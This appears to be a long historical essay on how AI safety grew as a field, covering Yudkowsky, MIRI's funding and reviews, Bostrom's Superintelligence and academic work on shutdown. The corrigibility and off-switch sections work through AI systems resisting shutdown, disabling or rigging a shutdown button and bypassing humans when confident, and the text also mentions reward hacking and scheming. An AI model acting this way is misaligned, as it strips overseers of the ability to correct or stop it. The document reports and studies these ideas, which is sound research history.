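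Reputation affected who received credit. In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman imagined arranging atoms one by one, but the talk was largely forgotten until Drexler cited it in 1981. Clinton quoted Feynman when announcing the National Nanotechnology Initiative, while its planners, according to McCray, largely ignored Drexler's contribution. Feynman was a Nobel laureate who had said nothing about grey goo, so officials could use his vision without associating themselves with Drexler's controversies. But they did not build their programme around Feynman's atom-by-atom machines. A more respectable founder than Drexler might have received more credit, but might still not have got molecular manufacturing funded.

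### Followers, donors and the fate of the word

Drexler and Peterson recruited first from the space movement and then from Silicon Valley. Peterson thought programmers liked the idea of controlling atoms as precisely as they controlled bits. More than 500 people attended Foresight's 2001 conference, but few chemists took up Drexler's programme. Marblestone had the impression that many scientists avoided it because being associated with speculation and alarm could damage their careers. Yet Smalley, a leading chemist, told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology, although the book did not win him over to assemblers. Some of Drexler's other readers later moved into AI safety.

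The money came from technology entrepreneurs, such as John Walker of the software company Autodesk and Mitch Kapor of Lotus, and from programmers who gave a few thousand dollars each after making a few million when their employers went public. In 1996 Foresight announced a $250,000 prize for major advances. Smalley's new centre at Rice cost $33 million, according to MIT Technology Review.

Drexler's warning reached Congress, but officials soon turned their attention to more immediate risks. At a hearing in April 2003, Peterson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified, and long-term dangers dominated the discussion. That December the initiative held a large workshop on nanotechnology's effects on society without any of the futurists, and its report concentrated on nearer-term problems, including the risks of nanomaterials. By 2005 even Foresight was playing down self-copying machines. It had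 adopted the mission of ensuring "the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology", using "nanotechnology" in the broad sense its members had once resisted.

In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, the physicist Jones (2011) argues that nanotechnology is better understood as a social and political project than as a new scientific field. Most scientists funded by the initiative still called themselves chemists, physicists or biologists.

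## AI safety: who paid for the field and who joined it

Eliezer Yudkowsky left school after the eighth grade and never went to university. As a teenager in the 1990s he posted to the mailing lists of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Cryonics and Eric Drexler's ideas about nanotechnology were common topics there. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with money from Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and his wife Sabine.

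The institute originally meant to build a machine more intelligent than people, and to build it soon. Yudkowsky then came to think that such a machine would be disastrous by default, because its designers would not know how to give it goals that match human values. Researchers now call this the value alignment problem. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later funded the institute, says the institute's staff were writing about the problem in depth by 2001, when very few other people gave it much attention.

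### Why Wiener and Good did not start a field

Scientists with excellent credentials had raised the danger decades earlier. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), warned in *Science* that a machine might pursue the goal its makers gave it rather than the one they meant, and act too fast for them to intervene. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could control it.

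Wiener and Good each published the warning and went back to other work. Wiener died in 1964, and Good spent most of his career on statistics. Computers in the 1960s were far too weak for a student to write a thesis on controlling a superhuman one.

Their standing may even have been a handicap. The sociologists Frickel and Gross argue that senior academics risk the least by breaking with the mainstream, but senior academics also have successful careers to return to. Yudkowsky had no such career, and could spend decades on one unpopular question. He also started at a better time, because by 2000 the internet had made some people rich enough to pay for this kind of work, and many of them were already interested in computers.

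### Thiel and the Singularity Summits

The best-known early donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who offered $100,000 in matching funds in 2006. That year the institute helped organise the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. The summit became an annual conference on the future of AI and attracted people who might never have read a self-published essay. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, credited the summits with bringing in the philosopher David Chalmers, who later wrote academic papers on the subject.

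Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, also valued the summits as a place to spread its ideas. In an exchange published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

### Karnofsky's critique

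Donors often asked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, for an opinion on the Singularity Institute. In a post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010), he wrote that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained why in a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky had started. He first attacked the plan to build a "friendly" AI that would reshape the world according to goals its designers had proved safe. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof, because nobody could test the theory before everything depended on it. Muehlhauser agreed that the task was extremely hard but replied that the institute had only ever promised to reduce the risk. He thought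 the objection mattered only if there was a safer alternative.

Karnofsky distinguished an agent, which works out the best action and carries it out, from a tool, which only shows that action to the user. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays one, and it has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky argued that most software works as a tool, that a very intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent, and that the institute had ignored the idea.

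Yudkowsky answered this point in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that a safe tool would need much the same research as a safe agent, since both need a model of the world, a way to choose among plans and an understanding of what the user wants. A tool might also recommend a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and no human could check that it would work. If programmers then told the tool to prefer plans that people understood or liked, it would start choosing plans for their effect on the reader. He added that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Good had not thought of tools as the obvious answer either, so the institute had not been negligent in failing to discuss them. A lot of software already acts without asking, such as the program that adjusts a car's fuel mixture. Muehlhauser added that if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

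Chatbots that answer questions came before capable agents, as Karnofsky would have expected. But companies then turned the same models into agents, which Muehlhauser had predicted they would have reason to do.

Finally, Karnofsky objected that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump from specialised programs to a machine better than people at everything. He thought ordinary progress might make the institute's theory useless long before such a machine was built. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed, and put the chance that the theory would be irrelevant above 90%. Muehlhauser replied that the case for research did not require a sudden jump, only that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not automatically do what people wanted.

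The rest of the post was about the organisation, and here the institute conceded much more.

| Karnofsky's complaint | The institute's answer |
|---|---|
| It had published no clear reply to basic objections | Muehlhauser agreed that many of its arguments were vague, and said that writing them up took time and money |
| It had few impressive endorsements | It had not tried hard to get them, though the leading AI textbook discussed its ideas |
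| It avoided tests of its own ability, such as commercially useful inventions | Commercial projects would be a distraction, but it should seek quick feedback where it could |
| Its staff believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational | Muehlhauser thought they were more rational than most people, but had often overestimated themselves |
| They spent their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of theory | The institute had to attract donors and talented people before it could hire a research team |
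| Someone stole $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget | It had merged its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly |

Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that he had lacked the ability to run the institute and had known it. Muehlhauser recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

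Some supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation because the stakes were so high. He and Yudkowsky both rejected this argument. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to set their money aside until there was a better option.

### What the missing endorsements meant

Four years later Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had reversed his opinion of the subject, though not entirely of the institute. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and gave his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

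He had once treated the lack of endorsements as the most important fact about the institute. He assumed that any important question has a community of experts, and that if they ignored Yudkowsky, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to write down. He guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of these counterarguments.

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He came to think that most of their colleagues had no particular reason to believe the risks were unreal, but were uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious. When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, because its message was close to the institute's. Many took it seriously, and none that he saw used his argument about tools. He also learned that in reinforcement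 learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, it might be easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. By early 2015 he had concluded that the experts whose silence had worried him did not exist, because no academic field had the relevant expertise.

This is unusually good evidence about reputation, because Karnofsky wrote down his earlier reasoning before he knew how things would turn out. It comes from one donor, who relied partly on friends in the industry and was also warming to the institute's supporters for other reasons. But it shows that deferring to experts, though a sensible rule, works only if some experts have looked at the question.

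### The 2016 review

The institute had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and turned to full-time mathematical research. To decide whether to fund MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked for five of the institute's best recent results. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check.

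Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided the four papers among themselves so that two advisers read each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One of its staff, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper on computer-checked proofs impressed its outside reviewer. The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce about the same body of work in one to three years. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. AI has since advanced mainly through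 deep learning, so Karnofsky's 2012 objection about irrelevance looks strong on this point.

MIRI had predicted that, without long discussions, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. They were unimpressed, but by MIRI's own account their reaction was weak evidence of the work's quality. The sample was also slightly skewed, because Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff and wanted to avoid papers that Christiano had helped to write.

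Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. Nobody had measured this effect, but Open Philanthropy wanted the field to grow and shared many of MIRI's values, so it had little reason to invent the problem.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000, a third of what it would have given each year to help MIRI grow as fast as possible. It wanted to reward MIRI for publicising the alignment problem early, and it thought its own judgement of the research might be wrong. It chose the amount partly to show that it valued MIRI without fully endorsing it. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date. Until then, MIRI had relied mostly on individual donations, including a recent one of $300,000 from Blake Borgeson.

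### Larger grants and one enthusiastic reviewer

| Year | Open Philanthropy grant to MIRI | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.50 million |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85 million |

The 2017 increase came sooner than expected. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes this largely to a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. The outside reviewers had not seen this result in 2016, because MIRI had not finished writing it up and had asked to keep it confidential. Most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy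 sceptical of MIRI's research. But it had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about the research, and it now thought the work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

The reviewer's reputation mattered, since Open Philanthropy listed it among its reasons for trusting the review. But the reviewer had also read the work, so Open Philanthropy was relying on evidence of the work's quality as well as deferring to a respected name. By then it had also made more grants in the field, and it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

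The Committee for Effective Altruism Support investigated the next grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. With the 2020 grant, MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60% of its budget for two years. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, more than four times what MIRI spent in 2015. Part of the money was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with Delo, and other funders made up the difference (MIRI, *April 2020 Newsletter*, 2020). In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, more than the four grants together.

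### Where the money comes from now

According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million in August 2015. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, to distribute to researchers. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes a first round of about $6 million, open to applications from individuals, small teams and new centres. Researchers could now get funding for AI safety work without any connection to Yudkowsky.

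Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is now a much larger funder. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving, reports that it gave more than $205 million to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI in about two years from January 2024. That is roughly 50 times the two institutes' combined annual funding in 2015. The other main funders are AI companies, which pay for their own safety teams, and governments. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so many non-profits depend on donors connected to effective altruism.

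Relying on a few donors is risky. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund, which made large grants to the AI safety community. The fund closed within the year, when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

### Essays, fan fiction and cryonics

Yudkowsky's writing brought in recruits as well as donors. From 2006 to 2009 he wrote hundreds of essays on how to reason well, and in 2009 he started LessWrong for their readers. He then wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction in which Harry applies scientific thinking to magic. Muehlhauser called it a surprisingly successful way to get the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit the essays or the story with helping bring them into the field.

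This was partly deliberate. When Karnofsky complained that the staff were writing blog posts instead of doing research, Muehlhauser answered that a serious research team would need a few million dollars a year and brilliant, altruistic mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a movement to get both. Cryonicists and Drexler had also appealed to the public before they had much research to show, and scientists in neighbouring fields had resented it. Most of Yudkowsky's popular writing, by contrast, was about reasoning, so a computer science student could enjoy it for months before deciding whether to believe anything about AI.

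The links to cryonics and transhumanism probably lost the institute some respect. Yudkowsky had signed up to be frozen after his death and urged his readers to do the same. The blog essay *Practically a Book Review* describes early AI safety as the hobby of "a few weird transhumanists". But people who already took strange ideas about the future seriously were also the most likely to listen, so the associations that put off professors may have helped attract the first few hundred supporters.

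### What recruits said had influenced them

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of them doing or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future and includes much of AI safety. Eli Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the influences scoring highest on several measures included the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the ethicist Peter Singer, as well as the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bostrom's institute, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and local and university groups. LessWrong scored slightly lower. No influence received more than a tenth of the points on the main scale.

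About a quarter of the respondents had first heard of these ideas from a friend, partner or relative, at a median age of 20. A somewhat larger share had arrived through LessWrong or the Harry Potter story than in a broader survey of effective altruists that year. Many recruits had the credentials Yudkowsky lacked: 39% had or were working towards a doctorate, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities.

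Respondents were also more likely to report negative feelings about organisations and writings associated with the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's work, and to say that these had reduced the good respondents did. Some of these organisations and writings still had a large positive effect overall.

Open Philanthropy and its advisers invited only people they expected to have valuable careers, so the survey mostly collected success stories, as Rose acknowledges. It would have missed anyone whom Yudkowsky's reputation had driven away completely. The negative answers are therefore more informative than they look, because they came from people who had joined anyway. The answers also weren't anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which funded some of the organisations and might one day fund the respondents. Most of the influences date from about 2015 to 2018, so the survey provides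 little evidence about the institute's first decade.

### What company founders have said

Some of the people Yudkowsky influenced went on to build the technology he feared. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many of them in artificial general intelligence, had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman also said Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the technology, a barbed compliment to someone who was by then warning that it would probably kill everyone.

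The claim about DeepMind fits other evidence. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had commented on one of Yudkowsky's essays on friendly AI. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to Thiel, who became an early investor.

Amodei and Olah, two of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016, later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy reported that its advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's mathematical agenda was crucial to reducing the risk from AI. Researchers could therefore take that risk seriously without accepting MIRI's approach to it.

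### How many people work on it

A count from September 2025 arrived at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in a 2022 estimate by the same author.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | About 300 | About 600 |
| Governance, policy and advocacy | About 100 | About 500 |
| Total | About 400 | About 1,100 |

The author listed organisations, looked at their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on AI safety. By this estimate, the number working on technical AI safety had grown by about 21% a year since 2010, with most of the increase after 2020.

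These numbers are rough and include both undercounts and overcounts. The list gives 40 technical staff for Anthropic and 15 for OpenAI, and leaves out researchers who work on safety at organisations that don't use the label. A member of one Berkeley centre thought it had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed. But the list includes Apart Research twice, and counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre where someone on staff thought only about a quarter of the work was relevant. The fivefold rise outside technical research is especially doubtful. About half of those 500 people work at organisations that existed before 2022, so part of the increase probably comes from a wider search.

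The largest employers on the list in technical research and governance are both government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, with about 50 people each. MIRI, where the field began, is listed with ten technical staff and five people in advocacy, and a note that its technical work ended in 2024.

Interest among students has grown faster than the number of jobs. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

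### The charge of insularity

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Ahmed and co-authors argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study threats to human survival have merged into a single "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine how it builds community through web forums and career advice, forecasts AI progress, publishes safety research and runs prize competitions. These activities support one another, which they illustrate with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career with the community's help, takes a job building language models, and keeps up with safety research through the same forums.

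Much of this would be true of any successful young field. Frickel and Gross say that new movements need places where members can meet recruits, and bioethics had its own centres, fellowships and donors. AI safety is more unusual in how much it relies on one community for recruits, money and the readers who judge its research.

Transformer reports that many researchers publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Newcomers to the forum must earn the trust of existing members, and a professional job in alignment isn't enough to get in. Transformer also reports that funders and researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, friends and homes. Christiano, for example, who went on to lead safety work at a US government centre, is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving.

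Some critics say this has already harmed the research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers studying the inner workings of AI models reinvent existing methods because they ignore the academic literature. Another group of researchers compares studies of "scheming" by AI systems to the ape language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in chimpanzees read too much into what they saw. These critics want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

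The community's defenders can reply that universities did not want the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to that of people being recruited to a religion. Karnofsky had heard much the same in San Francisco in 2013. In those years, people who wanted to work on the problem had few options besides the institutes, forums and grant-makers that the community had built for itself.

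This explains how the separation began better than why it has lasted. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, or they were too busy. Rejection was not among the reasons he listed. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities, with no shortage of students.

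The slowness of conferences is a better excuse for not submitting to them, but a researcher can post a paper online the day it is finished and still submit it, as many other machine learning researchers do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time when new models appear so often.

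## AI safety: how the arguments entered universities and laboratories

In the 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future of machines on the Extropians, a mailing list for transhumanists. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish student with the same interests, was also on the list, and the two often corresponded. Bostrom took postgraduate degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and by 2003 had a research fellowship at Oxford, while Yudkowsky had no degree. Their early careers therefore allow a rough comparison of two people who made much the same claim with very different academic standing.

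In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Ough (2025) describes how Bostrom's institute at Oxford was funded. In 2005 the computing entrepreneur James Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, enough to employ a few people for three years. Staff liked to say that Bostrom had won Martin over at a dinner, though Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

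Bostrom hired people who would have struggled to get a job in an ordinary department, including Anders Sandberg, another Extropian, and Eric Drexler, whose plans for molecular machines had made many chemists wary. Staff did not have to teach, and the pressure on them to publish in journals eased over time. The institute first worked mainly on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, and moved towards AI in the early 2010s. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wrote a chapter for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. Ough treats the chapter as the moment Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia.

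### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) summarises its argument, which starts from a sudden jump in ability that leaves one AI system able to dominate the world. Almost any goal would lead such a system to seize resources and prevent interference, because both would help it achieve that goal. So unless its designers are very careful, building it ends in catastrophe.

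Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that turns the Earth into a factory because its goal is to make paperclips. Limiting the number of paperclips doesn't obviously help, because a machine told to make exactly a million can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for recounting them.

Much of the argument in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was already in the writing of Yudkowsky and his colleagues. Bostrom kept I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and the worry about misspecified goals. He also discussed, and credited to Yudkowsky, the proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He left out the fan fiction and the lessons in rationality, and presented the argument as an academic monograph with definitions, categories and notes.

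Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. Many AI researchers also took the book seriously, which surprised Holden Karnofsky.

Bostrom's transhumanism was no less odd than Yudkowsky's, so his Oxford post probably helped. But *Superintelligence* was also more systematic than anything Yudkowsky had published, and it appeared two years after deep learning began to transform the field. Burden and colleagues think the book and the new technology together attracted researchers and money. As a philosopher, Bostrom was still an outsider to computer scientists, though a well-qualified one.

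The book gave critics a definite set of arguments to answer, and some of the best critics were sympathetic to its concerns. Paul Christiano argued that a sudden jump is unlikely because slightly worse versions of a new technology usually come first. Drexler proposed that advanced AI might consist of many separate services, each doing a limited task, an idea close to Karnofsky's earlier defence of tools. Ben Garfinkel objected to predicting which design people will choose from what most possible designs are like. For example, engineers choose to have all of an aeroplane's windows closed, even though most possible arrangements leave at least one open.

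Burden and colleagues conclude that the danger does not depend on a sudden jump and that the other assumptions remain plausible but not certain. The most rigorous assessment they cite estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had faced objections like these for years, mostly from people outside universities.

### A letter that many people could sign

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers and people who worried about superintelligence in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed it, as did leading computer scientists, including Stuart Russell, the founders of DeepMind, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

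The letter stated Yudkowsky's central demand in its mildest form, that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", and did not mention human extinction. A professor could therefore support the research without endorsing any forecast. A longer document on research priorities did discuss superintelligence and cited work by MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. The many famous signatures on the letter are weak evidence that the signatories believed in the larger danger, and one of them, LeCun, later dismissed it.

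### Berkeley and "Concrete Problems"

Russell was better placed than Bostrom to persuade computer scientists, because he had co-written the textbook many of them had learned the subject from. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. He kept the claim that a capable machine with the wrong objective is dangerous, but dropped the ambition to design a perfect set of goals in advance. He proposed instead that machines should start out unsure what people want and learn it from how people behave.

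"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", also from 2016, went further in separating the research from its origins. Its authors came mainly from Google and OpenAI, and four of the six (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Christiano) were the technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy that same year. They described five ways in which a machine learning system could cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as the example:

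- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- If it earns rewards for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera.
- Its owner can't check every decision, such as whether it throws away a sweet wrapper or a lost phone.
- While experimenting with new ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

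A graduate student could run experiments on any of these. The second is a small version of Bostrom's worry that a machine will satisfy its goal in the wrong way. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that such accidents could be discussed usefully without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could make the discussion too speculative. Its passage on related work credited MIRI and Bostrom's institute, and described MIRI's approach as more philosophical. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda.

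### A machine that resists being switched off

The problem of machines resisting being switched off passed almost completely from outsiders into universities and laboratories. A machine that tries to maximise a score, whatever the score measures, will usually get more of it by continuing to run. In Russell's version, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The machine therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody has given it an instinct for survival.

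Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether programmers could remove this incentive. Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky worked at MIRI, and their co-author Stuart Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute. They called a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They wanted a machine that would do its normal job unless someone pressed a button, and would then shut down. It should neither prevent nor cause the press, and it should make sure that any machines it built also obeyed the button.

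The obvious method is to give the machine points for shutting down, but the right number is hard to find. In an invented example, the machine expects 10 points for finishing its job, there is a 40% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and the machine would lose 1 point by disabling the button.

If shutting down earns nothing, leaving the button alone is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. Disabling it is worth 9, so the machine disables it. If shutting down earns 20 points, leaving the button alone is worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 20) = 14, but making sure that someone presses it is worth 20, so the machine might deliberately do something alarming. With these figures, it has no reason to interfere if shutting down earns between 7.5 and 10 points. The range narrows as the machine loses fewer points by disabling the button. If it loses none, shutting down must earn exactly 10 points, the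 same as finishing the job.

Armstrong had devised a way to keep the value a machine expects the same whether or not its shutdown button is pressed, even as circumstances change. Soares and colleagues proved that, under their version of this method, the machine would sacrifice nothing to change the chance of the button being pressed. They then found two serious faults in the method.

First, if the AI writes software to run other machines, such as heavy machinery on a building site, it will make no effort to ensure that they stop when someone presses the button.

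The second fault is that the machine plans as if nobody will press the button, because its expected score is the same either way. For example, it might get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. The machine could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the machine would score this plan at 10 points and build the arm. Soares and colleagues ended by calling the problem "wide open".

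### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) took a different approach to the same problem. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Russell was one of his supervisors and co-authors. In the game, a robot considers an action worth *U* to a human, where *U* may be positive or negative. Only the human knows *U*. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, so both receive the same payoff.

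| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human lets it continue | Payoff if the human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | *U* | *U* |
| Propose the action and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. Acting at once is worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −6) = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a human who makes no mistakes will allow the action when it is worth +10 and press the switch when it is worth −6, so waiting is worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5 on average. The robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn from the human's decision whether the action is worth taking.

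Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version. With a perfectly rational human, the robot's gain from waiting over its next best choice is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }

The first term is the expected benefit from cases where the action is good, and the second is the expected harm avoided in cases where it is bad. Here they are 5 and 3, so Δ is 3. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both cases.

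The result changes when the robot is more confident or the human makes mistakes. In the last column below, the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| What the robot believes about *U* | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of +10, 50% chance of −6 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −6 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
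| Certain of +10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

An unsure robot defers to a fallible human, in the first row as long as the human errs less than 37.5% of the time. A confident robot bypasses the off switch because it expects the human's mistakes to do more harm than its own. This is sometimes right, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But designers can't make every robot extremely unsure, because such robots would be of little use.

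In MIRI's paper, Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about goals and doubted that it was enough to make a machine accept correction. They imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining. The machine might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

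In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) made a similar objection to the Berkeley approach. If a programmer's error gives the robot the wrong range of possible goals, the robot can lose its incentive to obey. The robot in the table's last row is certain that its action is worth +10, so it will bypass a fallible human even if the true value is −6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore solved an easier problem than the one MIRI had posed. MIRI wanted a machine that accepts correction even when its makers have misdescribed what they want, whereas the Berkeley game assumes that the makers have described their own uncertainty correctly. This assumption made a clean theorem possible and gave other researchers a simple model to extend, but it left out much of what had worried Yudkowsky.

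### What each paper received

| | *Corrigibility* | *The Off-Switch Game* |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' institutions | MIRI and Oxford | Berkeley, with one author also at OpenAI |
| Venue | Workshop at an AI conference, January 2015 | Main track of a leading AI conference, 2017 |
| Funding named in the paper | MIRI | Russell's centre, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, a Berkeley research centre and the US National Science Foundation |
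| Main result | No known solution | Proof that an unsure machine will defer to a rational human |

Main-track papers at large AI conferences usually face tougher competition than workshop papers. Support from the National Science Foundation is also a better sign of acceptance than the private grants. That support included a fellowship for Hadfield-Menell, who by 2021 was about to join MIT as an assistant professor, according to AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety. A student could now build a normal academic career on a problem that had come from MIRI.

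The comparison can't show how much the authors' standing mattered. The later paper had a positive result, which reviewers tend to prefer, and it used game theory that many of them already knew. MIRI's paper had also been accepted at the only venue its authors are known to have tried.

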